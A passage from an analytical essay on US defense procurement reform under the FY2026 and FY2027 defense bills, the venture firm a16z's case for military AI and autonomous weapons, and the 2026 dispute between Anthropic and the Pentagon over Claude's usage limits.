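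### Portfolio acquisition

Under the older arrangement, each weapon program had its own approved requirements, schedule and budget. A manager whose drone was failing could not switch to a better one from another program. The firm wanted one official to oversee a group of related programs and shift effort to whichever product worked.

Congress enacted much of this reform. Section 1802 writes the *portfolio acquisition executive* into law as the senior official for a set of programs, with power to trade cost, speed and performance among them. Section 1811 stops the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, from validating each service's individual requirements. Field sees a risk that the services will then diverge on systems they need to share.

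a16z presents the change as a move away from Soviet-style planning. But the executives still work within existing budgets. Suppose one of them has $300 million for three drone programs, $100 million each, and the first drone fails. The executive can recommend giving its $100 million to the second, but above modest limits the Pentagon needs the agreement of congressional committees to move the money. The new law did not change that, and the budget calendar behind the valley of death is also intact.

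Members of Congress have reason to keep control so they can spot cost overruns, as well as to protect local factories. With a separate budget line, they can see that a program is $100 million over its estimate. In a large flexible fund, a manager could cover the same overrun with money from a program that is doing well, and Congress might learn of it late.

### Past performance

A company bidding for Pentagon work generally has to show that it has done similar work well. Startups complain that they need a contract to build the record required to win one. a16z wrote that "only prior government defense contracts counted" under the old rules.

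Federal regulations already told agencies to let bidders cite private contracts, and not to rate a company higher or lower for having no relevant record. But the resulting neutral rating was still a handicap. If an incumbent is rated "substantial confidence" and a newcomer "neutral," a cautious officer can choose the incumbent and easily defend the decision.

The new Section 824 widens the kinds of past performance that officials may consider, and a16z says it expressly includes commercial use and testing. This helps a drone maker with thousands of private customers more than a company like Castelion, whose missiles have none, although Castelion's test results would count.

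Past performance gives a buyer some useful information. A company that has sold 10,000 drones to farmers has shown that it can manufacture, but it may never have kept aircraft flying in salt air for 15 years with a guaranteed supply of parts. Mavrookas (2025), in *To Secure America’s Future, We Must Fix Defense Procurement Now*, accepts that past-performance evaluations should make sure contractors can deliver, but complains that they have become "a shield to incumbents."

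### Who counts as nontraditional

The government's Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) are 19 rules on how contractors record and allocate costs. They are meant to stop a company from charging the expenses of its private business to a government contract that reimburses costs. *Full coverage* means all 19 rules apply, and *modified coverage* means four do. A company is nontraditional if it is not performing any Pentagon contract under full coverage and did not perform one in the year before the Pentagon invited bids.

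The firm wanted Congress to widen the definition of a nontraditional contractor. Congress kept the definition but, in Section 1826, exempted these contractors from three sets of rules: the duty to hand over certified cost data, the federal principles that determine which costs the government will pay, and the Pentagon's requirements for accounting and other business systems. The exemption has no dollar limit. A senior contracting official can waive it only in writing, with notice to Congress within 60 days. PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, which summarizes an interview with the procurement lawyer Dan Ramish, estimated that the exemption could cover more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base.

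Congress also raised the thresholds at which the rules begin to apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and GovWin IQ's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

| Rule | Threshold before | Threshold under the FY26 law |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost or pricing data | $2.5 million | $10 million, for contracts after June 30, 2026 |
| CAS on a single contract | $2.5 million | $35 million |
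| Full CAS coverage | $50 million | $100 million |

A hypothetical company, Tidemark, illustrates what Andreessen Horowitz still dislikes. Tidemark sells $400 million of underwater sensors a year to ports and offshore energy companies. In January 2027 the Navy gives it a three-year, $120 million cost-plus contract, without competition, to build a military version. The contract brings in $40 million a year, about 9 percent of Tidemark's sales. Because the contract is over $100 million and no exemption applies, it is subject to full CAS coverage.

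Tidemark therefore loses its nontraditional status for new Pentagon work until January 2031, a year after the contract ends. If the Navy wants another $20 million of military sensors in 2028, again without competition, Tidemark must certify its costs. Without the first contract, it would have been exempt at any price. The firm fairly calls this a "cliff effect," but the new law has raised the threshold, so an $80 million contract would no longer put Tidemark under full coverage.

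a16z wants Congress to ask instead whether a company relies on "significant" government reimbursement for research and bidding costs. Say Tidemark spends $55 million a year on these. If its accountants spread them in proportion to sales, the Navy contract carries 9 percent, or $5 million, and Tidemark's own customers and investors pay for the other $50 million. Tidemark would probably stay nontraditional. a16z proposes no figure for "significant," and it does not specify whether development work that the Pentagon orders directly would count.

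The same test has a much less appealing result for a company that sells $2 billion of missiles a year at fixed prices, only to the Pentagon. If private investors paid for the research, the government has reimbursed nothing, so the company counts as nontraditional however large it grows. Taxpayers would still pay for that research through the price of the missiles. Today the company would lose its nontraditional status with its first big contract awarded without competition. Several of the practice's companies hope to become missile makers like this one.

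Even the current definition has odd results. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) points out that it applies to each legal entity separately, so Tidemark could put the Navy contract in one subsidiary and keep the status in another. Large foreign arms makers always qualify, because the regulations never put them under full coverage of the cost accounting standards. Many other firms never lose the status, because the standards exempt small businesses, commercial products and fixed-price contracts won in competition. These exemptions undercut a16z's account of startups losing the status as soon as they succeed.

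### The dispute over cost data

When the Pentagon buys from a single seller, it has no rival bid to compare. The Truth in Negotiations Act therefore requires the seller to disclose its costs and certify that the figures are accurate, current and complete. If they aren't, the government can recover the overcharge. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made strengthening the act one of its eight requests for the FY27 bill, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has sponsored legislation with the same aim. Both worry that sellers will overcharge when they don't have to show their costs.

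The best-documented case is TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 of its spare parts, on contracts worth $29.7 million, and found profit above 15 percent on 46 of them, for a total excess of $16.1 million. Nearly all the contracts were below the threshold for requiring certified cost data, which was around $750,000 for most of the period and is now $10 million. The company refused most requests for cost figures. It repaid the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing, though the cost-data law did not require it to.

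In October 2024 Raytheon, part of the prime contractor RTX, agreed to pay $428 million to settle allegations that it had given the government false cost data on several contracts. Certification gave the Justice Department grounds to pursue the company, because the law required truthful figures. Reformers can fairly answer that certification did not prevent the overcharging, which went on for years.

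Their main reply is that competition lets the Pentagon judge prices without studying anyone's payroll. If three companies offer similar drones, it can compare their prices. The Government Contractor adds that officials must still determine that every price is fair and reasonable, using market evidence instead of costs. The paperwork also keeps companies away, so the Pentagon gets fewer bids.

The last point is the strongest. The argument from competition is largely irrelevant to the dispute, because the law never required certified data where there was adequate price competition, or for commercial products. The new exemption mostly matters in the remaining cases, where one company sells something that has no market price. A startup can get into that position quickly. Once the Marines have trained on its drone and built their software around it, only the startup can sell them the spare parts,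 and TransDigm made its excess profits on that kind of sale. A rule that exempted new companies for their first few contracts, and ended once they became sole suppliers, would address most of both sides' complaints.

Established contractors have a grievance too. The consultancy BRG warned in *New Year New Rules for Department of War Contractors* that companies still bound by the old rules may be at a disadvantage against exempt rivals. The practice would reply that incumbents have had the advantage for decades. Still, two companies offering the same missile can now face different audits for reasons largely unrelated to the product.

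### Purchasing officers and the November 2025 overhaul

The firm's fifth reform called for the Pentagon to reward speed and good judgment so that purchasing officers would be less cautious. a16z credits Congress with reforming how the Pentagon evaluates procurement officers. The law does require the Pentagon to introduce performance objectives for its civilian purchasing staff (Section 826) and to review the university that trains them. Field judged that nobody could yet tell whether this would change behavior.

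The danger is that the Pentagon could judge officers mainly on contract speed, which is easy to measure within a year, while a bad price or an unreliable engine may take five years to show up. Those officers would have little reason to press a sole supplier about its costs, and under Section 1826 they often no longer have the right to see them.

Hegseth had announced the Pentagon's own overhaul in a speech on November 7, 2025, six weeks before Trump signed the NDAA. He renamed the purchasing system the Warfighting Acquisition System, ordered the services to replace program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, and told them to look for commercial products first. He also wanted managers to stay longer in their jobs and to keep two qualified suppliers for critical parts of a program into early production. Keeping two suppliers is closer to NASA's successful practice than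 anything in the firm's five reforms.

The overhaul shares most of its ideas with the initiative, but it had become less ambitious by the time Hegseth announced it. Field noted that his draft memo went further than the speech and strategy that followed. The firm worries that a later secretary could reverse the whole overhaul with another memo, which is a sound reason to want the rules in law.

The Pentagon has continued to work on contract accounting reform. In a July 31, 2026 letter, its acquisition chief and acting comptroller asked companies how to bring audit requirements closer to ordinary commercial accounting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms*).

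### The FY27 bill

For the next NDAA, a16z asked for the two things Congress had refused: a commercial-first mandate like the Senate's old Section 824, and the contractor test based on reimbursement. It argued that investors need a "durable demand signal," meaning a rule they can expect to outlast the current officials.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the year's reforms as more modest than FoRGED and SPEED. The House bill would speed up the commercial reforms Congress had already ordered, and the Senate bill would test using commercial-buying experts on selected programs. Neither provision is the mandate the firm wanted. Lawmakers in both chambers also complained that the Pentagon was not using the flexibility it already had.

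Some provisions would burden investors. Section 815 of the Senate bill would restrict share buybacks and dividends at companies with Pentagon contracts. Both bills would by default give the government broad rights to use contractors' technical data, and a company that wanted tighter limits would have to prove it was entitled to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposed both ideas and predicted that the buyback rule would drive companies out of defense. A limit on buybacks would barely affect a startup that reinvests all its cash, but the data rule could matter a great deal to one whose main asset is its software.

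The House passed its bill on July 22, 2026, by 216 to 212. Most Democrats voted against it over the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that House Republicans had complicated matters further by arranging to attach a disputed voter-identification measure. By October the two chambers were reconciling their texts. They had not finished by early November, according to Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026), and the bill still appears to be pending in early December.

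The spending bill may matter more to the practice's companies. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the Senate's draft for fiscal year 2027 has $1.9 billion to buy munitions from "new entrants," including Castelion's Blackbeard missile, and another $118 million to continue the Army's development of Blackbeard. The draft also has $40.6 billion for multiyear purchases of nine established missiles, all from Lockheed Martin or RTX.

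## The case for military AI and autonomous weapons

The practice's procurement campaign is based on a view of what the next war will look like. Porter Smith and Ulevitch set out this view in April 2023, in the same essay in which they complained about cautious purchasing officers. They predicted that the winner would resemble "a distributed computer operating at scale," which collects data from many cheap machines and acts on it. In 2026 others at the firm added the moral argument that a democracy owes its soldiers machines that can take their place. By then the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute over who decides what such machines may do.

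### Weapons designed like a computer network

Cloud computing made servers cheap by making them interchangeable. Smith and Ulevitch wanted the Pentagon to treat much of its force the same way, as standard parts that small factories, some near the front, could replace quickly. They contrasted this with the B-21 bomber, which costs an estimated $700 million, 140 times as much as a Second World War B-24 in today's dollars. The comparison exaggerates the waste, since a B-24 could not get past modern radar.

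Interchangeable parts need common interfaces, the rules by which components exchange data or commands. If the Pentagon owns the interface between a drone and its camera, it can change cameras without the drone maker's permission, and a startup can compete to supply the new one. The essay cites the precedent of Have Blue, Lockheed's first stealth prototype. Its engineers took engines from the F-5 and a flight computer from the F-16, and built two aircraft for $30 million.

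Smith and Ulevitch preferred translating data between formats over making every system use the same one. STITCHES, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, searches for a path between two systems through existing translators, much as an English speaker might reach an Arabic speaker through a friend who knows French. Linking 20 systems directly takes 190 two-way translators, one for each pair, but 19 are enough to connect them all in a chain. But each extra step can lose detail or add delay, which matters when the data describe a moving target.

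They also wanted the Pentagon to update weapons remotely. When Russia jammed Starlink terminals in Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX engineers on another continent identified the jamming and sent out a fix. Military equipment normally needs exhaustive testing after any change, so the essay called for automated tests, and for quicker recertification when an update only switches on a feature already built into the software. In *Building for the 10 Day Challenge*, Brown (2025) described how his company, Applied Intuition, took ten days to make an Army squad vehicle drive itself. Soldiers were training with it within weeks. That is impressively fast, but Brown gave no failure rate, and automated tests catch only the failures their designers thought to simulate, while an enemy will look for others.

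The last technical proposal was to spread a network over many small nodes so that it could survive the loss of any one. When Ukraine sank the cruiser Moskva, Russia's Black Sea Fleet lost the ship whose radar had protected it. Starlink then had more than 3,500 satellites, so losing one would have had little effect on its service.

### Who controls the connections

Starlink is an awkward model for the essay's proposal that the Pentagon own its interfaces. SpaceX, in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested, owns the satellites, writes the software and controls where the service works. Even if the network can survive the loss of hundreds of satellites, its users still depend on the company's consent. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack.

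Lattice, the software that links Anduril's drones and sensors, raises a similar problem. Outside developers can build on it, but Anduril sets the terms. If enough of the military's equipment came to depend on Lattice, the Pentagon would struggle to replace it.

The two goals can coexist if the Pentagon owns the interfaces and the company keeps the code behind them, just as a phone can have a standard charging port and a secret design. But a commercial product comes with its seller's interfaces, and the commercial-first rule the firm wants would discourage officials from asking for changes. Open interfaces help startups break in, so a company that already runs the platform has good reason to resist them. The firm has invested in both kinds of company, and it will have a financial reason to drop its support for open interfaces when Anduril is the incumbent.

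### The duty to send machines

Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026) make the moral argument in *No Man Left Behind*, which the firm published in May 2026. They open with the costly American effort to recover the crew of an F-15 shot down over Iran. They argue that the state asks young people to fight under a covenant that it will send them only when necessary and give them every advantage in getting home. In their view, a democracy breaks that covenant if it sends a 19-year-old when it could send a machine.

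Their best evidence comes from battlefield rescue in Ukraine. Around Bakhmut and Avdiivka, attack drones struck vehicles within seconds of reaching open ground, so ordinary evacuation became nearly impossible in places. Ukrainian units fitted stretchers to agricultural drones and sent remote-controlled vehicles along the deadliest routes. Penny and colleagues argue that rescue and attack rely on the same technology. That is largely true of navigation, but a rescue robot never has to choose whom to kill, so the argument for building one isn't enough to justify autonomous weapons.

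They also want the Pentagon to buy attritable systems, meaning those cheap enough to lose, "like ammunition, not like aircraft carriers." That makes sense for a drone that may last one flight. But the Pentagon habitually buys too little ammunition, as its shortage of anti-ship missiles shows. Drones also go out of date faster than shells. If the Pentagon stockpiled 100,000 drones in 2026, an enemy might be able to jam their radios by 2028. Smaller, steady orders from factories that can change designs would probably serve the Pentagon better than a large stockpile.

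### What Operation Spiderweb destroyed

Penny and colleagues' main evidence that autonomy works is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025. Trucks carried 117 small drones deep into Russia in wooden sheds, and the drones took off from the sheds. The essay credits the attack with "forty-one strategic bombers destroyed or damaged" and an estimated $7 billion in losses.

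Both numbers come from Ukraine's government, which claimed 41 *aircraft*, including radar planes. US officials told Reuters that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Satellite images also confirmed far fewer than 41 losses. The essay's cost estimate, "in the thousands of dollars," is also too low. At its own price of $400 to $500 per drone, 117 drones cost between $47,000 and $59,000, not counting the trucks or a year and a half of preparation. The attack was still an extraordinary bargain, because Russia no longer builds the bombers it lost.

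The larger problem is that Spiderweb was mostly not autonomous. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, and the pilots controlled them through Russian mobile networks. Ukraine's security service said AI helped with aiming and served as a backup if the signal failed. The attack is excellent evidence that cheap drones and good smuggling can be effective, but it doesn't show that a machine can choose its own targets.

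### Whether autonomy makes war easier

Critics worry that leaders will go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers die. Penny and colleagues reply that nobody says Kevlar or the medevac helicopter encourages war, and that keeping casualties high to restrain politicians "is not a coherent moral position." They are right that no decent policy can depend on soldiers dying. But a leader with enough machines may not have to send any soldiers, whereas one who issues body armor still has to send them and answer for those who are killed.

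In survey experiments for their 2018 book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support military action by drones than by ground troops. The results show that public support for using force depends partly on who is at risk. But the experiments used hypothetical missions and remotely piloted aircraft, and they measured public opinion rather than what presidents do, so they can't show that autonomy causes wars.

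In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya did not need approval under the War Powers Resolution, partly because US forces faced little danger. By reducing the risk to troops, machines could therefore help the state keep its promise to bring soldiers home while making it easier to break the covenant's other promise, to fight only when necessary. Critics can object to that without wanting more casualties, and they could ask Congress to require a vote on machine-only wars too.

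Another objection is that autonomous weapons remove the human reluctance to kill. It draws on the combat historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that most American riflemen in the Second World War never fired. Penny and colleagues acknowledge that his research is contested, and answer that the leaders who order wars never shared whatever reluctance riflemen had. One of the leaders they cite, Harry Truman, had himself commanded an artillery battery in France in 1918, but their distinction is still a good one when applied to starting wars.

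But reluctance also matters after a war begins. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and the villagers they were killing. A machine built to follow orders would not have done that. It also would not have killed out of fear or revenge, as people do, so autonomous weapons could make atrocities more or less common. The greatest danger is that a commander could give a criminal order and no longer need anyone's cooperation to carry it out.

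The remaining worry is that a country with a temporary lead in autonomy will want to use it before rivals catch up. Penny and colleagues point to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States used the bomb "zero additional times." The word "additional" excludes Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed during that monopoly. The monopoly is also a single case, and many things besides restraint, including the small size of the early arsenal, could explain why Truman did not attack the Soviet Union.

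Penny and colleagues' explanation of nuclear peace doesn't apply to drones either. They write that the bomb anchored deterrence "by being too costly to use," but attritable weapons are attractive because they are cheap to use. A government can send 50 drones against one radar station without risking the end of the world. Penny and colleagues even cite recent American operations against Iran and Venezuela as demonstrations of autonomy, but those operations are also examples of a country using its advantage.

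### Iwo Jima with perfect information

To show how autonomy would save lives, Penny and colleagues reimagine the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, which left 26,000 Americans killed or wounded. In their version, small drones watch the island for weeks and map every tunnel entrance. An AI system ranks the targets, strikes them all at once and sends tiny drones underground after the survivors. Instead of Marines storming the beach, a small special operations team takes the airfields.

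The essay's argument depends on the AI system knowing which defenders are dead. In 1945 American commanders wrongly believed that their bombardment had destroyed most of the Japanese positions. The essay asserts that the system "cannot make the same error," because it requires confirmation and can tell a suppressed position from a destroyed one. This assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. A silent bunker may be wrecked, or its crew may be waiting, and software can't see through collapsed rock to find out, even if it weighs the available evidence more carefully.

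Suppose the island has 1,500 positions and the system is right 97 percent of the time when it marks one destroyed. Once it has marked them all, about 45 still work, and the small team walks into them. Intelligence agencies still have trouble judging how much damage a strike has done. After the United States bombed Iran's buried nuclear sites in June 2025, a leaked early assessment estimated that the strikes had set the nuclear program back by months, while the CIA's director soon said years.

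The scenario is also unusually easy. Japan had evacuated the island's civilians in 1944, so the system rarely has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Americans get future weapons, while the defenders keep their 1945 equipment and have no jammers, decoys or drones. A war with China, the essay's main concern, would be very different.

### What is known about reliability

Militaries classify most tests of AI targeting, so outsiders have little evidence by which to judge it. In one of the few public results, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, Army personnel correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. Those figures are already old, and today's models are probably much better, but the Pentagon has published no comparable figure for them.

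Reuters reported that in a 2025 Navy test off California, a Saronic drone boat stalled, and a rival company's boat ran into it and vaulted over the deck. The Wall Street Journal described another Navy test that year in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software failed. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development. That is fair, and neither test involved choosing targets, but the claim that an AI system *cannot* err needs much better evidence than this record offers. Such evidence will be harder to get because in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office cut to about half its staff.

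In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Amodei defended the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical. He offered no test data, but companies seldom volunteer that their products are unfit for something a large customer wants to be free to do.

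### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, traces the dispute to January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree. Amodei refused on February 26.

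The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have let it compel the company's cooperation. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon chose the label, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. It notified Anthropic on March 4 and two days later ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

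Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it may not punish the company by telling agencies and contractors to cut unrelated ties.

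The Washington appeals court instead ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the military considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

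On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the request still appears to be pending. The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

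### Who should set the limits

Ulevitch sided with the Pentagon. He told Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, "I don't want to be the person they call" about whether the military may "hit the enter button." He trusts a system of elected leaders and the laws they make to oversee the military. Andreessen Horowitz also has a commercial interest here because it invests in OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal while Anthropic's was collapsing.

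Michael made a fuller version of the argument at the firm's summit in March, in an interview released as The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026). He said he had found AI contracts with dozens of restrictions, including one on planning any operation that might lead to a strike. He also said several military commands depended on a single supplier, whose model could in theory stop working mid-operation. Then, by his account, a senior executive at the supplier asked whether the military had used its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael conceded that surveillance law might need updating, but said a company could not make that decision for 350 million people.

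Anthropic describes its role much more narrowly. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two limits concerned broad categories of use. He had also said that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. The accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic had loosened its terms by the time of the dispute, and asking about a raid does not necessarily mean objecting to it. But under the terms Amodei describes, nobody would have to call him before a strike, so Ulevitch's complaint largely does not apply.

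Michael's worry about depending on one supplier is much stronger. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. Musk's refusal over Crimea is a good example. The remedy is a second supplier, which the Pentagon found within months.

Anthropic's two limits should also be judged separately. The limit on autonomous weapons is mostly a manufacturer's judgment about what its product can safely do, like a warning an engine maker would be expected to give. The limit on surveillance is a political judgment, so Ulevitch's appeal to elected government has force there. Amodei answers that the law has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.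 A contract is a poor substitute for a law against that, because it protects nobody once a competitor accepts the work.

Refusing a supplier's terms is different from punishing the supplier, and the practice should care about the difference because the commercial software it wants the Pentagon to buy normally comes with conditions on its use. TechNet and other technology trade groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government. A startup deciding whether to sell to the Pentagon now has to consider that if negotiations fail, it could also lose business with other military contractors.
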